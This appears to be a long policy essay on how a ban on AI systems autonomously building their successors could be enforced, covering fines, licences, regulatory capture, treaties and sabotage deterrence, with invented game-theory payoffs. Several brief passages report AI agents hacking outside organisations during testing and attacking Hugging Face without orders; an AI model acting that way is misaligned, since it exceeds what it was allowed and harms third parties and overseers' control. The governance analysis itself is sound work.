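The cigarette companies asked for immunity before they withdrew their commercials together, and some AI companies have asked for something similar. In September Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Both could be right, because companies may be free to share safety information but not to agree on how fast each will move. Koenig (2026) wrote in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

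American enforcers were mostly unsympathetic. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he was considering an update to the government's guidance and had offered to meet any frontier developer, but that none had asked for a meeting by mid-September.

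Guidance would protect companies less than an exemption would, because it only describes how an agency intends to use its discretion, and private plaintiffs can still sue. The existing guidance, from 2014, covers only technical information about cyber threats and does not clearly permit companies to coordinate release dates or the pace of research. The broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors offered some explicit safe zones, but the Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the agencies had not replaced them by the summer of 2026. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research ventures, gives only partial protection.

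Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court ruling about professional engineers and doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh benefits such as safety against harm to competition. A third thought the government should regulate the developers directly instead.

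A national law would avoid most of the difficulty of an industry pact. Developers that each obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another, so they need no antitrust exemption. They also don't need to trust a rival to keep a contract that a court might refuse to enforce.

### What a statute could add

Amodei's November outline for legislation would make compliance compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines, according to Diario TI. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. They could also stop developers from training or deploying models above certain capability levels if safety had not improved to match. A qualified agency would set those levels, and Amodei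 proposed no figures. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the authorities would have to follow clear procedures before blocking anything.

The power over internal use matters most for a ban on AI systems building their successors, because a developer can break such a ban without releasing anything. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's framework from June already included a power to "block or pull" models and used the agency that certifies aircraft as its example. Unlike an aircraft, which carries no passengers until it has passed inspection, an AI model can start improving its successor as soon as its training ends.

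A ban would also fit a proposal by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They argue that the law should regulate large developers as companies, much as it regulates banks and insurers, rather than regulate particular models or uses. Rules that define a dangerous model by, for example, the computing power used to train it may quickly go out of date. An inspector also could not learn by testing a model whether people or AI systems lead a company's research, because that is a fact about the company.

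Existing law does little of this. Huijts writes that internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside the EU's AI Act. The EU is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations during testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents.

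The main American state laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, deal largely with transparency. SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to send California summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in using their models internally. But it doesn't forbid them from using AI to build its successors, and its highest penalty is $1 million per violation. Zvi Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate one as its real policy.

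In early December, Amodei's five principles were still an outline, not a bill. According to Mowshowitz, the bills Amodei asked Congress to pass concern export controls and chip security. Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders's bill to outlaw superintelligent AI would not stop AI systems from building successors that fall short of superintelligence. Anthropic's lobbying also raises doubt. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reported that an Anthropic draft bill that became public in October would have overridden state laws, although Amodei argued in November that states should be free to pass stricter ones.

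### A fine of 3% of turnover

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a ban carried the same maximum, a developer with a yearly worldwide turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

In the earlier model, a lead is worth 10 and a developer gains 3 by racing while its rival complies. With a second inspection after each alarm, inspectors prove 68% of breaches that last a year. To deter a breach, the penalty must therefore be above 3/0.68, or about 4.4, which is 44% of the value of the lead. A fine of $1.5 billion deters the developer only if the lead is worth less than about $3.4 billion.

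A lead is probably worth much more than that. Clubic puts the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI at $1 trillion or more each. If being ahead adds even 1% to the value of a $1 trillion company, the lead is worth $10 billion.

| Value the lead adds to a $1 trillion company | Value of the lead | Fine needed to deter cheating | Share of a $50 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34% | $3.4 billion | $1.5 billion | 3% |
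| 1% | $10 billion | $4.4 billion | 9% |
| 10% | $100 billion | $44 billion | 88% |

These figures use a ratio of 3 to 10 from an invented model, and a developer that feared a disaster more would need less deterrence. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that a 3% maximum is too low for any breach that could change who leads the industry.

Regulators also often fine companies less than they could. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under its Digital Markets Act, a law on competition between large online platforms. Meta's fine was less than 0.5% of its yearly profit. According to *Reviewing European Antitrust Activity in 2025* (Kirkwood, 2026), many people suspected the Commission had kept the fines low to avoid a quarrel with the Trump administration.

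### Penalties that arrive in time

The size of a fine matters less if the developer can keep racing while it appeals. In the repeated version of the model, a cheating developer gains 3 per quarter. If inspectors have a 30% chance of catching it each quarter, the breach lasts 3.3 quarters on average and the developer gains 10. If it then keeps racing through two years of litigation, its total gain rises to 34. If each quarter of racing also carries a 20% chance of an unassailable lead, the developer has an 83% chance of getting one during those two years alone.

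A two-year delay is plausible. In April 2025 a federal court found that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising market, but the judge did not decide on remedies until September 2026. She ordered changes in Google's conduct but declined to break up the business, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). A regulator enforcing a ban would therefore need the power to stop suspect research first and argue about the fine afterwards. That power would make false accusations more harmful, so a court should review each order within days or weeks.

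| Instrument | Is it larger than the gain? | Does it arrive in time? | Would anyone really use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Not at 3% of turnover, if a lead is valuable | No, if the company can race during an appeal | Quite likely, though perhaps for a small amount |
| Loss of the licence to train frontier models | Yes, because it takes away the lead | Yes, if it applies before a trial | Doubtful against a national leader |
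| Denial of computing power | Yes, for a developer that rents its chips | Within days | Doubtful, since suppliers lose money too |
| Forfeited deposit | Only if the deposit is very large | Yes, because the company has already paid | Likely, if a trustee decides |
| Personal liability of managers | Possibly, because shareholders can't serve a prison sentence | Trials are slow, but the threat works in advance | Uncertain, because prosecutors must prove what managers knew |

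A licence to train new models is better suited to punishing a breach than a licence to do business. A regulator would hesitate to close a company completely, because customers would lose a service they depended on. Suspending only the company's right to train successors leaves its existing products on sale but removes most of the benefit of cheating.

Denying a developer computing power would achieve much the same without its cooperation. Cloud companies could stop renting chips to it, and Nvidia could stop selling them. But developers such as Google and Meta have their own data centres, which officials would have to enter. Suppliers may also own part of the developer. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both have large stakes in Anthropic, according to aicentral. A law would have to compel such suppliers to cut the developer off, because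 doing so would reduce the value of their own investment.

A deposit solves the problem of delay by shifting it to the developer, which has to go to court to get its money back. Suppose a lead is worth $10 billion and the deposit is $4.4 billion. With two rounds of inspection, an honest developer has a 0.5% chance per year of a wrongful finding, so it can expect to lose about $22 million a year to mistakes. That seems tolerable for a company of this size. A deposit of $44 billion would be much harder to raise, especially for a newcomer, and would keep small developers out of the industry.

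Making executives personally liable avoids the limit on what a company can pay. A chief executive might risk shareholders' money but not a prison sentence. However, managers could try to escape punishment by not finding out how their researchers worked. American law deals with a similar problem in accounting by making chief executives certify their companies' financial reports. A ban could likewise require a named executive to certify that people had led the research behind each new model. This would help deter outright lies, but an executive who interpreted "led" loosely could still sign in good faith.

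Amodei's proposals would leave ordinary liability in place. But a developer pays damages only after someone has been harmed, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed very large numbers of people.

### When the government does not want to punish

A government that sincerely intends to punish a breach may change its mind once one happens. The cheating developer may by then have the best AI system in the world, and stopping its work would give up that advantage. Trump has given developers reason to doubt that he would punish a breach. In May 2026 he cancelled the signing of an order on reviewing new models because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he would not do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026).

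Developers would therefore weigh any penalty by the chance that the government imposes it. If they expect the government to punish only half of proven breaches, the fine needed to protect a $10 billion lead rises from $4.4 billion to $8.8 billion, and if they expect it to punish one in four, to nearly $18 billion. The government is probably least likely to punish the breaches that matter most, because a developer becomes more valuable to its government as its lead grows.

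The credibility of a threatened punishment also depends on the penalty. A fine moves money from a company to the treasury and leaves the country's AI research intact, so a government can impose it without much regret. Halting the research is a far better deterrent, but the country would lose part of its lead. A government could instead make the offending company share its methods with domestic rivals, which would remove the company's advantage while keeping the country's. That threat might be more credible, but carrying it out would give more companies a dangerous technology.

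One remedy is to let several bodies punish the same breach. In 2026 the Justice Department settled a monopoly case against the ticket seller Live Nation on terms that critics thought too favourable to the company. A group of states continued the case without the department and won a jury verdict, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). If state prosecutors could enforce a ban on AI-driven successor development, a developer could not rely on the president's goodwill to escape punishment. Federal law would have to leave them that power, which is a strong reason to object to bills like the one Anthropic drafted. However, a state where a developer employs many people may be just as reluctant as the federal government to punish it.

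### Repeal and dilution

A government can also repeal the rule. In October 2023 President Biden signed an order that required developers to share safety test results for their most powerful models. AGORA, a database of AI policy, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Trump revoked it when he took office, and seventeen months later he signed an order that revived a form of government review, according to PPC Land. A draft from May allowed 90 days for each review. After objections from the industry and David Sacks, the final version allowed 30 days, and participation was voluntary.

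A president can cancel a predecessor's order alone, but repealing a statute takes an act of Congress, so a ban in a statute would be considerably more secure. Developers would still have to consider the possibility of repeal. A developer that expects repeal within a year or two has reason to buy chips and hire researchers in advance, so that it can race as soon as the ban ends. It may also start breaking the ban early, hoping that nobody will prosecute under a law about to be repealed. Under American federal law, repeal doesn't by itself cancel penalties already incurred, but Congress can choose to cancel them.

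The ban might also lose support if it worked, because after a few years without a disaster, voters would see the slower progress but not the disaster the ban had prevented. Supporters could slow repeal by requiring, say, a year's notice, which would at least give every developer the same chance to prepare, but a later Congress could remove that requirement too.

### Who controls the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, objects that Amodei's plan depends entirely on the regulator. Freedom Bunker reported his complaint that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. An official who can block a model could offer to do so for a competing company in return for political support or a later job. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, argued similarly in a blog post quoted by The Indian Express that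 a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules under the protection of an antitrust waiver.

Companies can also influence a law before any regulator exists. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) describes how technology companies responded in 2019 to calls for a ban on police use of facial recognition. Several said they supported regulation, and Washington state passed a Microsoft-backed law that provided for optional audits instead of a ban. Brennan and colleagues fear a weak federal AI law that makes the industry look supervised while stopping states from doing more. They also note that the Trump administration has challenged the independence of enforcement agencies and dismissed two FTC commissioners, so an AI regulator could face similar pressure.

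Supporters of a ban can reply that a captured regulator could do little to a small startup under a law like Anthropic's June framework. The framework would cover only developers that train very large models and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The regulator could still favour one large developer over another, but published reasons, quick appeals and a second enforcer in the states would make favouritism easier to expose and correct.

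A regulator that approves each model, sets capability thresholds and extends waiting periods makes many decisions that a company might try to influence. A flat ban on full recursive self-improvement would leave fewer such decisions, because the regulator could not grant anyone permission. The regulator would still have to decide whether people had taken a real part in the research, and a captured regulator could accept a token human role from one developer and reject it from another.

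## Countries and developers outside the ban

A ban's success depends on who joins it as well as on whether those who join comply. Inspections and penalties can secure compliance, but they don't apply to a capable rival that never signs. For example, an American law could stop every American developer from using AI to build successors while Chinese developers continued to do so. If a Chinese developer then took the lead, the ban would have failed to achieve what the Americans wanted, even though they had all complied.

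In the model of developers A and B, each gets 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Suppose a third developer stays outside the ban and has a probability *x* of taking the lead before the ban ends. If it does, A and B each get −3, as a lone complier does. Complying is therefore worth 4 − 7*x* on average. Assuming the outsider doesn't change the value of an open race, the ban is worth having as long as *x* is below about 43%. The ban doesn't have to include everyone, but its members need to be fairly confident that nobody outside can overtake them while it lasts.

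### How quickly an outsider could catch up

An outsider that starts nine months behind the restrained members and advances 1.5 times as fast would gain half a month on them every month and catch up in 18 months. At twice their speed, it would gain a month every month and catch up in nine.

| Outsider's starting gap | Months to draw level at 1.25 times the members' speed | At 1.5 times | At twice |
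|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| 9 months | 36 | 18 | 9 |
| 12 months | 48 | 24 | 12 |

The speeds are invented, but the gaps are realistic. According to the Associated Press, Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The research group Epoch estimates that Chinese models trail by about seven months, counting from public release. ChinaTalk adds two months to that estimate, for a total of about nine, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for longer.

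The table assumes that both speeds stay constant, and it measures the gap in months of progress at the members' new, slower pace. Measuring the gap this way understates how long catching up takes. Suppose that everyone now advances at twice the old pace and that a ban slows its members to 1.2 times the old pace, as in the earlier estimate from METR's figures. A nine-month gap at today's pace is 18 months of progress at the old pace. An outsider that keeps its present speed gains 0.8 months of old-pace progress on the members each month, so it needs 22.5 months to catch up. If the ban lasted only a year, the members would lose a little over half their lead.

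The outsider may also slow down as it gets closer, because part of its speed comes from copying the members. According to ChinaTalk, the think tank IFP estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and that the Chinese companies recover about half of the lead this should give the Americans through *distillation*, training a model on another model's answers. If an outsider moves at 1.5 times the members' speed until it is three months behind, and at only 1.1 times after that because it has little left to copy, it needs 42 months to draw level, instead of the 18 it would need at a constant 1.5 times.

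American companies are trying to make their models harder to copy. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. The safeguards hide a model's reasoning, but users can still see a coding agent's actions, and coding is the skill that matters most for automating AI research. In the distillation campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February, the Chinese developer MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges and concentrated on coding agents.

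A ban on using AI to build successors wouldn't stop its members from selling the AI they already have. A Chinese developer could buy access to an American coding agent through the resellers that ChinaTalk describes and use it for research that the ban forbids the agent's own maker to do. The ban would need tighter controls on who can use its members' AI, or they would speed up the work of developers outside it.

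### Why countries stay outside treaties

No world government exists to force countries to join a treaty, so the treaty has to be worth joining and staying in. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett called a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He found that when many countries are involved, such a treaty can attract most of them only if full cooperation would achieve little more than each country acting alone, and that few join if cooperation would achieve a great deal more.

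A simplified version of his argument shows why. Suppose each of ten countries loses 4 units if it restrains itself, and each one that does so gives the same benefit to all ten, including itself.

| Benefit that one country's restraint brings to each country | Gain per country if all ten restrain themselves | Members of a self-enforcing treaty | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
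| 0.45 | 0.5 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 7 | 70% |
| 1.5 | 11 | 3 | 30% |

When each member's restraint gives every country a benefit of 1.5, the members of a treaty of three get 4.5 each and lose 4 by restraining themselves. If one left, the other two would get only 3 each and would abandon the treaty too, so no member gains by leaving. In a treaty of four, each member gains 2 after subtracting the loss, but one that left would get 4.5 from the restraint of the other three. As the treaty becomes more valuable, fewer members are needed to make it worthwhile, and staying outside while they restrain themselves becomes more attractive.

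Unlike in this example, very few countries can build frontier AI. If only the United States and China matter, neither can rely on the other to keep the ban alone, so each has a reason to stay in. But a country that left an AI ban might turn a head start of a few months into a permanent lead, whereas the countries in Barrett's example gain nothing lasting by leaving.

Smaller countries could become a problem later. If both large powers followed the ban, a country with cheap electricity and no AI law could invite their researchers to move there. It would gain a new industry while still enjoying most of the safety the ban provided.

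A treaty with many members may also require very little of them. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom responded to the claim that states keep most of their treaties without much enforcement. They argued that most treaties require only modest changes from what states would have done anyway. They called the size of that change the *depth* of cooperation, and argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because states are more tempted to cheat on them. The same is true in the model of A and B, where a developer is less tempted to break a milder rule than the full ban.

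Their argument is a good reason to be wary of an AI agreement that everyone signs quickly. Perfect compliance with a ban on full recursive self-improvement would prove nothing while nobody could achieve it. Such a ban could still be worth signing early, since countries may find it easier to give up an ability that none of them has yet.

### What the Montreal Protocol offered and threatened

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did attract nearly everyone, and it asked for real changes. It set limits on CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer, and later amendments phased them out. Every member state of the United Nations has joined. Its designers used three devices:

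- It would take effect only once at least 11 countries, which together accounted for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.
- Members had to stop buying the chemicals from non-members and, later, stop selling to them.
- From 1990 a fund paid poorer members' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Barrett later argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade limits changed countries' incentives. Once enough countries had joined, staying out was worse for a country than joining, so each country wanted to join if the others did, much as in an assurance game.

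The Montreal Protocol also had advantages that an AI ban would lack. American officials estimated that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if no other country cut CFCs, and chemical companies could sell substitutes. Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air, wherever in the world a factory releases them.

An entry-into-force threshold would be easy to copy but would have to be based on something other than computing power. If American companies have 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, the United States could come close to meeting a two-thirds threshold by itself, and the ban would take effect without China, the most important rival. A better threshold might require every country with a developer less than a year behind the leader to ratify first.

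The closest counterpart to limits on trade is restricting access to advanced AI chips and the tools used to make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee, on Anthropic's behalf, that access to such chips and tools was the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the AI gap with the United States.

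But the Montreal limits encouraged countries to join because they stopped applying to any country that did. Suppose that an outsider's payoff is 7 if it races while the members hold back, and 4 if it joins. If export controls reduce its payoff by the same amount either way, it still does better by staying out. If the members lift the controls when it joins, it does better by joining as long as the controls would reduce its payoff by more than 3. American controls on China don't give it a reason to join, because no Chinese promise about AI research would end them.

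Lifting limits on chip sales is risky, because a country could join the ban, buy a large stock of chips and then leave, which would make it a more dangerous rival than before. Renting out computing power is safer than selling chips, because the owner of a data centre abroad can cut off a customer within hours. But on 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

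Payments matter less, since China isn't short of money for AI. Members could offer it computing power, or access to the leading companies' models and discoveries, much as in the bargain that Stafford and Trager modelled.

### A treaty backed by force

The most detailed proposal for a treaty ban comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led jointly by the United States and China. Members would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. They would also monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. People could keep using existing models.

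This forbids much more than a ban on AI-driven successor development would, because it also stops human researchers from training a larger model. But inspectors could mostly count chips and would seldom have to judge whether humans or AI had led the research.

The draft also bans research that brings superintelligence closer, because a limit on computing alone would soon be too weak. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a training run at the limit would match one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today, slightly more than training GPT-4 took.

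The draft allows members to take "protective actions" against any state, whether or not it has signed, if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, members must first try milder measures such as sanctions. After that, they may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force.

This threat could well be believable to a small country that depends on imported chips, but it is much less believable to a nuclear power. The treaty therefore needs both the United States and China as founding members and would achieve little if either refused. MIRI's team concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

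### Slowing down behind export controls

Amodei would deny China chips so that it stays behind while democratic countries slow down and seek its cooperation. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* attributes the democracies' lead in computing power partly to export controls.

If the controls work, the outsider can take much longer to catch up. At 1.5 times the members' speed, it would close a nine-month gap in 18 months. If a shortage of chips cut its speed to 1.2 times theirs, it would need 45 months.

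80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that a slowdown need not give China the lead, because China keeps up only with American help. ChinaTalk goes further, concluding that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate its own developers. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. But this argument applies best to delayed releases. If the United States limited the research itself, as a ban would, ChinaTalk expects it to lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it.

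In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks America's lead over China is larger than Amodei believes, and that China would not push the frontier much further if it caught up. If so, competition from China is a weaker objection to a full pause than Amodei suggests.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, doubts that the plan would win China's cooperation. It describes four levels of agreement that Amodei would seek with Beijing, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to the missile limits in the SALT agreements of the 1970s. The column objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

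The column also applies the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which a follower may race to overtake a leader that pauses. In that model, a greater fear of catastrophe changes the follower's mind, and taking away its chips doesn't increase that fear. According to the column, Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing. The criticism seems fair if the aim is to get China to join, but it matters less if the aim is only to slow China down while others prepare.

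### Deterrence by sabotage

A third approach needs neither a treaty nor a secure lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now of Meta, argues that states will sabotage a rival's attempt at AI dominance. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could escalate from spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs to missile strikes on data centres. They expect AI research that runs without people to be one of the triggers, so MAIM would in effect enforce a ban on full recursive self-improvement against everyone, including those who never agreed to one.

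Sabotage could also start a war, and the threat of it deters a rival only if the rival expects the other side to carry it out. Suppose that A races while B holds back, and that B's government can restore mutual restraint by sabotage. Let *W* be the harm B expects from doing so, including the danger of retaliation. B then gets 4 − *W*. B would get 1 by racing again, so sabotage is better only if *W* is below 3. If A is about to gain a lead that B can't overcome, B gets −3 without sabotage, so sabotage is better as long as *W* is below 7. The threat is therefore most believable when A is about to gain that lead, but B is also most likely to act too late if it waits until then.

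Critics have focused on that moment. David Abecassis of MIRI's Technical Governance Team warned in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI systems might improve themselves too quickly for rivals to notice and respond, so the line would have to come earlier. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND, called the comparison with nuclear weapons misleading. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires states to strike first, on uncertain evidence, at a project that its owners could disperse or protect.

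In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without orders, and Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If American agents accidentally broke into a Chinese laboratory, a Chinese government that expected sabotage might well mistake the break-in for sabotage.

### Trump's refusal and China's terms

President Trump rejects the idea that the United States should hold back. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports his view that the country must not lose its lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". He has also dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

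His position fits the model if he thinks that a lead is worth more than twice the loss from a disaster, or that a disaster is very unlikely, because premise 1 fails in either case. The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax".

In its official statements, China is more supportive of international rules but does not offer to slow down. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 said that AI should always remain under human control, and opposed using technological monopolies and coercive measures to hold back other countries' AI. Xi Jinping used almost the same wording about human control when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and also asked for the two countries to coordinate against AI's risks, according to Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper citing the state news agency Xinhua.

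After the September summit, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That would give China more influence than a rule designed by American companies. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a Global Times passage attacking Amodei's September essay as an attempt to exclude China from AI governance and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The export controls that Amodei wants to keep make that charge easier to believe.

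Chinese developers seem no keener on pacing. They released 16 models in one month around the time of Amodei's essay, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. A DeepSeek engineer rejected pacing because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

### What governments have agreed so far

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a dialogue between their governments on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. At their Washington summit in September, they named it the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, planned a round of talks for November, and added a channel for reporting AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start working, which incidents would justify using it,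 or what each side would have to disclose.

Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both governments to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, though it expected no treaty. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described more modest aims. The two sides would warn each other of serious incidents and share good practice in testing models and "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

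Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two countries still disagreed over AI chips and export controls by the Shenzhen meeting, and that they expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

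During the UN General Assembly in September, Finland and Norway led a declaration that calls for human control of frontier AI and proposes a global oversight regime. *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (2026), an Armenian report from mitk.am, says that 22 countries adopted it, including Australia but not the United States or Britain. British officials feared that signing formal agreements at this stage would alienate the White House.

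Britain has its own plan, a "Manchester Compact" on AI that Andy Burnham proposed on 30 November for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents; independent experts should be able to check how well developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good.

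| Initiative | Who takes part | Does it ban anything? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China | No. The two sides talk and warn each other |
| Finnish and Norwegian declaration | 22 countries, without the United States or Britain | No. It proposes an oversight regime that does not yet exist |
| Manchester Compact | The G20, if its members agree | Not as outlined. Burnham warned about recursive self-improvement, but none of the four guardrails forbids it |

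The first guardrail could become a ban if the G20 concluded that people cannot intervene when AI systems do all the research. Burnham has asked the AI Security Institute to publish draft standards before the Miami summit, which may show how much human control he has in mind.

Leaders also would not sign the compact until a summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. That is four months after the AI Futures Project's median date for AI that outperforms human experts. In the meantime, Britain may struggle to keep even its current access to the technology. The White House has told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American testers have cleared them, mitk.am reports.
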